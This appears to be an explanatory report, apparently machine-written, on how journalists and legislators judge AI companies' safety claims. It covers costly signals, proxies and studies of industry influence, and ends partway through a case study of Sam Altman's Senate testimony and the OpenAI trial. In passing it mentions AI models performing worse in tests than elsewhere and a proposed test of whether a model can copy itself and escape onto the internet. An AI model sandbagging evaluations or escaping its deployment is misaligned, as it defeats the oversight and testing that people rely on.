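# How journalists and policymakers judge whether AI companies' safety claims are credible

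## Why outsiders judge AI companies by rules of thumb

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make many public claims about safety. A company typically says that it tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and that it adds safeguards or delays a release when the tests find a problem. Journalists repeat or challenge these claims. Legislators weigh them when deciding whether a new law is necessary, and regulators when deciding how closely to look at a company, but hardly any of these people can check the claims themselves.

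Outsiders therefore rely on rules of thumb, or heuristics, which are quick tests for judging something without examining it directly. These tests use proxies, which are visible signs that stand in for the safety work outsiders cannot see, such as the size of a company's safety team or its signature on a pledge. The result is the company's safety credibility, meaning how far outsiders believe that it does what it says about safety.

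Outsiders judge AI companies much as diners judge a restaurant whose kitchen they can't enter, by looking at the hygiene certificate in the window. The certificate is useful because an inspector with no stake in the restaurant checked the kitchen and was free to give it a bad mark. If the owner had printed the certificate himself, it would look nearly the same, but diners would learn very little from it. Most of the signs people use to judge AI companies are closer to a certificate printed by the owner.

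### What outsiders cannot see

Developers have information that outsiders mostly lack about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, counts this gap among the main obstacles for policymakers. Some of the secrecy is justified. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model for chemical or biological weapons, since those details could help an attacker. But companies can also use secrecy to hide bad practice, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

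Published test results are of limited help to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues argue that readers can rarely tell from them exactly how the company ran a test, or whether anyone softened or left out the bad findings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, though the two averages are not directly comparable because many of the criteria had been rewritten and new companies added. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

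Outsiders can learn about a released AI system from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only inside the company provides none of this information, and the leading companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must file their trial plans and results with the regulator before and during testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes policymakers and the public as poorly equipped even to measure the risk from AI used inside the companies.

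A few outsiders do get to examine the companies' internal models. In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the published version notes wherever it leaves out something important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but this is much better than having to trust the companies. Private contracts usually govern such access, though. Brundage and colleagues found that the public seldom sees the terms and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments.

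Even with complete access, outsiders could not fully determine whether an AI system is safe, because that is partly an unsolved scientific problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models sometimes perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere, good test scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can yet give a firm numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm. But outsiders have some hope of answering the narrower question of whether a company keeps its word about safety.

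### Few experts and little time

Legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first part of 2026, according to *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described congressional staff who arrive with little more to go on than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Congress used to get advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A newer team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office does part of that work, and company-sponsored briefings fill much of the remaining gap.

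Congress was short of expertise before the current AI boom. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important" and only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. Lawmakers also have little time, and the Washington Examiner reports that they often receive massive bills a few hours before the vote.

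Reporters are not much better placed. Radio Ink's *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists’ Top Challenge* (2026) reports that 49% of the 1,899 journalists surveyed in 2026 by Cision, a media-services company, named thin budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads as a top challenge. Cision's own announcement, *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026), says that 66% rely on press releases and other publicity material for story ideas. The 66% figure may well be too high, because Cision has a business interest in it and found its respondents through its own database and a press-release network.

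Companies publish a system card (or model card) with a new model, describing its testing and known risks, and these documents are getting longer. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and the specialist who reviewed it online in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* admits to skipping parts. A reporter on deadline will read the summary at most. This card's summary was wrong until 25 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk of misaligned behaviour given there from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. The error was small and made the model look worse than the company had found, but anyone who had read only the summary before then had the wrong rating.

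### Cheap talk and costly signals

The usual explanation of how a visible sign can reveal something about work that nobody can see comes from the economist Michael Spence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his 1973 model. An employer cannot observe how able a job applicant is, so she offers a higher wage to applicants with a certain level of education. Able applicants get that education and less able ones do not, provided that it is sufficiently harder for the less able. If it is equally hard for everyone, either everyone gets the degree or nobody does, and the employer learns nothing.

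The same condition carries over to companies. Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth an amount B to any AI company. An act separates serious companies from careless ones when

cost to a serious company < B < cost to a careless company.

A costly signal is an act that a company not serious about safety would lose too much by imitating. Letting in an independent auditor who may publish whatever she finds could qualify. Any company would spend money and staff time on the audit, but a careless one would also see its failings in print. A blog post about responsibility is cheap talk, because either kind of company can write one in an afternoon. Outsiders can use this reasoning without trusting the company. They need only assume, as *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) puts the theory, that rational actors do what they expect to benefit them on balance.

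CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, works with a looser definition. There, a signal is costly if the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for failing to follow through. CSET distinguishes four ways of running up that price:

- tying one's hands with a public commitment, for instance to test models
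- sinking costs at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities
- accepting costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification
- paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret

Under this definition a promise can be a costly signal, and many arguments about AI companies are about whether a particular promise is one. Breaking a promise carries a penalty only if someone is likely to notice. When a company promises to run tests that no outsider can observe, the expected penalty falls towards zero and the promise becomes cheap talk. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, holds that declarations of ethical commitment cannot work as signals on their own and must reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock adds that a company may be unable to send a very costly signal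 and still compete with companies that do not send it. Brundage and colleagues describe the result, in which responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims and spend less.

Safety-washing means presenting work or promises as safety measures when they do little to reduce risk, and it can be done without lying. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on the tests that researchers use to measure safety, describes how people tend to count research as safety research because a safety team released it, even when it mostly makes models more capable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the idea to whole organisations, which can pass off capability gains as safety gains and treat safety as box-ticking.

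### The signs that people use

Eight proxies come up again and again in press coverage and in legislatures.

| Proxy | Why it might carry information | How it could be faked |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' stated beliefs | A founder who fears the technology has a motive to spend money on safety. | Anyone can profess a fear, and this one also advertises a powerful product. |
| Testimony to legislators | A witness who lies to a legislature risks prosecution and disgrace. | A witness can stick to hopes and intentions, which nobody can later prove false. |
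| Team size and computing pledges | Staff and computing power are expensive, and the company could have used them on products. | A company can relabel existing staff, or announce computing power and never hand it over. |
| Signed commitments | A signature gives critics a text to hold the company to. | Vague wording and weak enforcement make signing almost free. |
| Published safety frameworks (which dangerous abilities a company tests for, and what it will do if it finds them) | Stated tests and thresholds let outsiders spot a breach. | The company writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. |
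| Outside grades | A grader without a stake in the result compares companies on the same criteria. | A company can improve its paperwork to suit the criteria and leave its practice alone. |
| Former employees' accounts | They saw the work, and speaking may cost them money or a career. | A company can buy silence with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it, and a critic with a grudge can exaggerate. |
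| Reputation | It draws on years of conduct, and a scandal can destroy it. | Publicity can build it too, and it can outlast the conduct that earned it. |

Outsiders know about some of these weaknesses. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026), and Raw Story reported that Republican lawmakers dismissed the warnings as a money grab (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). A month later, Curi (2026) described in *Washington's message to AI execs* lawmakers and White House officials who had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. The distrust extends to people who might know better than anyone. Olson (2026) observed in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few really trust the safety advocates who come from deep inside the industry either.

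This kind of suspicion is itself a rule of thumb, and it can be wrong because a company can profit from a true warning.

There is already a little evidence about the proxies that exist on paper. Voluntary commitments are legally unenforceable public promises that companies make to governments, and a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies had kept earlier ones unevenly. Safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Wan and colleagues, who grade companies on transparency, acknowledge that those which wrote their own transparency reports and engaged most with the scorers did considerably better. That is partly appropriate because their index measures disclosure, but a reader who treated the score as a measure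 of safety would be rewarding companies for diligent paperwork.

### Questions to put to each case

Ten cases between 2023 and December 2026 show outsiders relying on these signs. The same questions apply to all of them:

1. Which proxy did outsiders rely on?
2. What did they conclude from it?
3. What did anyone find out later?
4. By which route did it come out: a leak, an audit, a subpoena, the company's own disclosure?
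5. How long did that take?
6. What did the company answer?

How a finding came to light matters because not every method can be repeated. An auditor can return the next year, but a leak depends on one person's conscience and willingness to take risks. Delay matters because legislators vote and newspapers publish before the finding comes out. The account should include the company's response because the finding may also be incomplete or mistaken.

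A proxy can mislead in two ways. It can give false assurance by making weak safety work look sound, as when a legislator drops a requirement because a company has already signed a pledge, even though the company isn't keeping it. It can also raise a false alarm by making sound work look weak. A company might have a tiny safety team because its ordinary engineers do the safety work, or might look worse than its competitors only because it publishes more of its own failures. False alarms also do damage, because a company that gets bad headlines for candour has a reason to be less candid next time.

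Ten cases cannot establish how often each proxy fails, because journalists are more likely to report a broken pledge than a kept one. Suppose companies make 100 pledges and break 10 of them, and that reporters uncover five of the broken pledges and document three of the 90 kept ones. A reader of that record would put the failure rate at more than 60% when it is really 10%, and the five undiscovered broken pledges would pass for kept. Nobody knows these numbers for real companies, so the record could overstate or understate the failure rate. False alarms are probably the least documented of all, because a company under unfair suspicion often cannot clear itself without disclosing the files it wanted to keep private.

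## Studies of how reporters and lawmakers get and weigh information

Hardly anyone has studied directly how reporters and lawmakers decide whether to believe an AI company about safety. Most of the research covers earlier steps, such as who gets to speak to them and what catches their attention. The samples are often small, and much of the work was done before today's AI companies became well known.

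### What policy experts say about industry influence

The closest study to the question is a set of 17 interviews from January and February 2024, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Their subject was regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. The interviewer showed experts in AI policy a table of the ways an industry can exert such influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI. They most often named these six:

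| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers, or lend them computing power, and so shape what they study. |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important information and release what suits them. |
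| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to executives because of their expertise or social standing. |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles, co-host events and build ties with journalists. |

Deferring to status is a rule of thumb that lets officials judge a claim by who makes it. One interviewee said some elected officials echo executives' views because they want to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". Another said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and present "the builders" as people who understand AI too well to fear it.

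Such deference is understandable, because people in the industry often do know more. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that served the company. A legislator who cannot tell the two apart has to accept both or reject both.

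One expert said that companies selectively share examples of their own responsible conduct, partly to suggest that regulation is less necessary and partly to shape officials' idea of good practice. The experts also worried that voluntary commitments and company-written safety policies could set the agenda for regulation and persuade policymakers that companies were being thoughtful. This is the closest the interviews come to addressing safety claims. Wei and colleagues add that companies can be sincere in joining voluntary commitments and that self-regulation is often beneficial.

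The experts disagreed more about the media, and two of them pointed out that some outlets are strongly hostile to technology companies.

These counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how much it sways anyone. The experts were mostly observers. Only one was a serving congressional staffer and one a former staffer, while the rest worked at universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The sample was not random and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

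*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor based on documented incidents. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and influence over how people talk and think about AI is among the most frequent kinds. This supports what the experts said about agenda-setting, but it is still evidence of what companies do, and lawmakers may see through some of it.

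### An experiment on legislators' attention

Only one of these studies used a randomised experiment to test how lawmakers respond to information about AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They wrote six versions of the message and assigned them at random. Some versions told a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or one about competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

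Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and expert information raised it by about as much. The 30% is relative, so if 10 in every 100 legislators in the comparison group had engaged, 13 in every 100 would have done so after receiving a story. In both parties, legislators engaged equally whether the message stressed economic competition or social and ethical harm. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed AI laws or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

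The experiment had a strong design for its question. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, describes it as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the legislators who received stories were more interested in AI to begin with.

But legislators who engaged with a message did not necessarily believe it. A legislator may open a fact sheet because she doubts it, or sign up for a webinar to hear the other side, and some of the clicks may have come from staff. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards whether they had accepted the message, and the measure did not include their votes. The experiment varied the message but not the think tank behind it, so it cannot show whether legislators would have trusted the same words less from OpenAI or more from a university.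 The results suggest that a vivid anecdote can get a legislator's office to look at a safety issue as well as a technical briefing can.

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes experiments in a Southern state legislature in which researchers gave randomly chosen legislators information about a bill and then checked whether their positions changed. The same discussion covers a study of legislators who moved to a new committee mid-term. Colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If lawmakers treat AI the same way, many of them never assess a company themselves. They copy a better-informed colleague, whose mistake about a company could spread to lawmakers who have never heard its claims.

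### Who testifies

Witness lists show whose accounts legislators hear in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's table lists 21 witnesses. It lists eight under the technology industry alone, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another three combine an industry label with academia or research, and two more are former industry insiders. The industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first eight are counted and 62% if all thirteen are. The remaining eight were academics, media executives and their trade associations, and one state official. The table lists nobody as working in civil society at the time of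 the hearing, although one witness had done so before.

Leach also traced what happened to witnesses' claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach found that senators often dropped the industry's own caveats. The finding depends on one researcher's reading of selected passages, with no count of how often senators kept the caveats, and it concerns claims about AI's benefits, not its safety. If senators drop caveats from safety claims as easily, they could describe a test that a company only plans to run as one it already runs.

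Some hearings have been more lopsided. In the introduction to a 2025 *Transcript* of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI competitiveness, Lima-Strong names four witnesses, all of them company executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave.

Lawmakers who consult academics may still hear from people with ties to the industry. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 of 22 academics who took part in an AI roundtable organised by Representative Ro Khanna had ties to large technology companies. The count includes people whose only tie was research funding or a link to an organisation that received it, and the project acknowledges that some of the 15 had criticised the industry. Such ties are a reason to ask for disclosure but weak evidence that someone's testimony is biased.

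Public hearings are only part of what lawmakers hear. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission officials that year were with industry. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Sarah West, the institute's managing director, links the friendly tone of Altman's Senate hearing to a private dinner he had held for lawmakers. West could not prove the connection, but such a dinner would not appear in a list of hearing witnesses.

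### Whom AI news quotes

The best-known early study of AI news is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), in which Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles. Industry accounted for 33% of sourcing, nearly twice academia's share and six times the government's. The summary gives the 33% as a share of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of unique sources.

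Nielsen also describes Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Most of this work came before ChatGPT.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People working in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those quoted, while civil society made up only 3.5% of the people mentioned. The Times called industry insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat also noticed that the coverage cast some actors as heroes and others as villains, with Anthropic and OpenAI as one such pair. The analysis covers one newspaper and does not give the number of articles. Its percentages also don't measure whom reporters believe, since a story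 about a company's lawsuit will quote the company whether or not the reporter finds it credible.

A newer study, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), found the opposite tone in three leading American dailies. Their coverage was mostly cautious and emphasised present uses over speculation. It was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Including an outside source may make an article more sceptical, but reporters may also leave one out when the story is a routine product launch with little to dispute. A content analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

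Only one of these counts touches on a company's reputation for safety. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma, which evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Sentiment toward Anthropic was not much more positive than sentiment toward its competitors, despite its emphasis on safety. Sentiment is a poor measure of credibility, though, because an article can be gloomy while fully accepting a company's safety warning, or cheerful about a new product without mentioning safety.

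Source counts also don't measure whether reporters check what their sources tell them. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that outlets rarely check later whether a product worked as described. If Porto is right and reporters treat safety promises the same way, a company risks little by quietly breaking one.

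### What surveys have asked

Surveys of lawmakers have mostly asked about AI itself and who should regulate it. The polling firm YouGov conducted *MP survey 2023* for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. It found that 44% of British members of Parliament were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that the sample was 108 members and that 6% believed existing regulators had the necessary skills. Another YouGov survey for Appraise asked more than 100 members which uses of AI they trusted. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

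American surveys have similar gaps. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators as part of a study of how AI becomes a partisan issue, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025). An anonymous poll of Ohio legislators in March 2026 had six questions about AI use and policy, and 40 members answered. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

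None of these surveys appears to have asked lawmakers which AI companies they believe about safety, or why. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 12% trusted AI developers to give safety adequate priority and 70% distrusted them. Legislators might answer quite differently, since some have met the executives and attended briefings. The poll also asked about the companies as a group, so it doesn't show what makes one more credible than another.

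The evidence on technology reporters is even thinner. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) describes reporters who disagree about how to frame and source AI stories and are working out their own ethical rules as they go. It is a piece of journalism and is not based on a survey.

### Questions, letters and laws as evidence

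Without direct surveys, the next best evidence is how lawmakers respond when a company makes a safety claim. A legislator with five minutes to question a chief executive has to choose which claims to challenge. If she asks how many people work on safety, she is treating team size as informative, and if she asks for the results of a particular test, she is not satisfied with the company's assurance that it ran the test. The questions New York City councillors asked at a 2026 hearing are evidence of this kind. A letter can reveal more than a question because lawmakers usually name the promise at issue and ask for documents, and the company's reply or silence goes on the record.

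Laws show what legislators were willing to leave to the companies. Legislators who require a company to publish its safety framework are relying on publication to expose bad practice. If they also require an outside auditor, they probably doubt that outsiders could learn enough from the company's own account.

Lawmakers' questions in hearings and the laws they pass may not show whether they believe AI companies' safety claims. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 congressional hearings, was built partly to help researchers tell real deliberation from partisan signalling. Its transcripts end in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether the recent AI hearings were deliberation or signalling. A legislator may ask a hostile question for publicity, and one who asks nothing about a claim may believe it or may never have heard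 of it. A weak law may reflect lobbying or a shortage of votes more than confidence in the companies.

For reporters, the equivalent evidence is the published story. It shows whether the reporter attributed a safety claim to the company or stated it as fact, and whether she quoted anyone who could contradict it. It does not show unreturned calls or paragraphs that an editor cut.

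## What Sam Altman and Elon Musk said about safety, and what their companies did

Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and both have warned that AI could end humanity. Altman now runs OpenAI. Musk fell out with him, left, and later started a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Their public warnings go back years and are easy for reporters and senators to find. These warnings can easily lead people to assume that the two men will build AI carefully, and both have encouraged that assumption under oath.

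### Altman asks the Senate for a licence

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. The official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives Altman's answer:

- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away
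- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for instance whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet
- audits by independent experts from outside both the company and the agency

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that works at a human level in many fields. He did not want it to apply to the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for a threshold, Altman suggested a model that could help create new biological agents, or one that could manipulate people's beliefs. He wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers.

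Altman also said that OpenAI tests extensively before releasing any new system and brings in outside experts for reviews and independent audits. He said it had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, then its latest model. When Senator Chris Coons raised the question of how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release, Altman cited the six months again and added that the company had used them partly to decide what its standards would be. Coons was short of time and steered him back to a question about training methods.

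Senators took the request for regulation as a mark of good faith. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the day historic and said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman also looked better in contrast with Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI without creating an agency for the technology itself. Senator Lindsey Graham told her he could not understand how she could say that.

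Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. An executive without shares has one less motive to cut corners, so the answer gave some reason to trust him, but it covered only OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that at a trial three years later, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with businesses in which Altman holds a stake, including the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion.

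Journalists noticed how friendly the senators were. According to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, lawmakers largely treated Altman as a responsible steward of an inevitable technology. A Washington Post reporter found the hearing much less combative than Mark Zuckerberg's and Jeff Bezos's first appearances before Congress. Some 60 lawmakers had heard Altman speak at a private dinner the evening before. Quartz also called his request for regulation a smart manoeuvre, since a company that expects rules benefits from helping to write them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was the open sceptic at the hearing. He told senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and that companies can move away from their original missions over time.

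Altman's request for licensing could in principle have been a costly signal, because a licensing agency might put OpenAI out of business and he agreed with Graham that it should have that power. But the expected cost of such a request depends on how much it raises the chance of a licensing law. Suppose licensing would cost a company $1 billion and its chief executive's endorsement raises the chance of a law from 2% to 4%. The endorsement then costs the company $20 million on average, and the company immediately gains a Senate committee's goodwill. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Licences can also protect a large company from newcomers, although Altman's wish to spare start-ups counts against that motive.

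### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time. Five weeks after the Senate hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a report for TIME, revealed what OpenAI had been telling officials there. The report drew on documents obtained through freedom of information requests to the European Commission, including a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee.

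The drafts sorted AI systems by risk and imposed strict duties on "high risk" systems, covering transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3, should not be labelled high risk merely because someone could use them in a risky way. It objected in particular to an amendment that would have applied the label to any system that could produce text or images people might mistake for human work. It also sought exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. One request, to let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment, had an obvious safety rationale.

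The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included much of what OpenAI wanted. It left out the amendment and set a shorter list of requirements for powerful general models, including risk assessments and measures against illegal content. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

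OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had changed substantially since 2022, and that it supported the goal of safe AI in Europe. Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then said the company had no plans to leave.

What Altman said in Washington and what OpenAI sought in Brussels do conflict, but less than TIME's headline suggests. OpenAI's paper was about GPT-3, and Altman told senators that he did not want licences for models of that kind. Someone can consistently want light rules for weak systems and a strict agency for dangerous ones.

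Two things are harder to explain away. First, OpenAI argued in Brussels that a general model is not high risk in itself and that the danger lies in particular uses. This was close to the IBM position that Graham found incomprehensible, but senators heard it only from IBM. Second, OpenAI had described its safety measures at length as a reason to avoid the high-risk label, but Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the company said no when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. If OpenAI was already taking the measures, a law requiring them should have changed little for the company.

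### Altman's second hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasted this with his 2023 testimony, in which his "number one" recommendation was a licensing agency. Lima-Strong also noted the shift, and described all four executives who testified as urging a hands-off approach.

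Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, called the lawmakers at the 2025 hearing "largely friendly and deferential", much as reporters had described the senators who heard Altman ask for regulation in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the committees had different members and interests, but it suggests that Altman's warm reception in 2023 was partly due to who he was, as well as to what he proposed. He told both hearings that OpenAI was not like other companies. In his written statement for the second, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that it "is not a normal company and never will be".

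The head of an AI company should be able to change his mind when the evidence changes. AI models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2023, however, and so closer to the thresholds that Altman had named, which should have made the agency he proposed more urgent. The disadvantages of delay, above all in competition with China, could have moved him the other way. But Graham had already raised China in 2023, and Altman had answered that the world needed some set of standards with global effect. A defender can reasonably reply that Chinese companies were much stronger competitors by 2025, though the new view also suited both OpenAI's interests and the mood of the committee.

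### Memos, depositions and a trial

The hearings did not establish whether OpenAI's safety reviews worked as Altman had described. Accounts from inside the company came out over the next three years, first through journalists and then through a lawsuit.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Fortune (2025) reported that senior executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had also doubted his fitness for the job at the time. The most specific safety complaint appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. According to the summary, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned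 that the committee had approved only one.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, allege a pattern of deception and manipulation. Tech Brew adds that Amodei's notes ran to more than 200 pages, and that the documents portray a company whose safety commitments weakened under commercial pressure. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason for caution about his interpretation, but he took the notes while still at OpenAI.

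Three weeks later, some of the same people gave evidence under oath when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk had sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024 for abandoning the nonprofit mission. In a recorded deposition, Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. In one example, reported in AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, the internal group that examines models before release.

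Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products and dissolved her team in 2024. She also said that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports.

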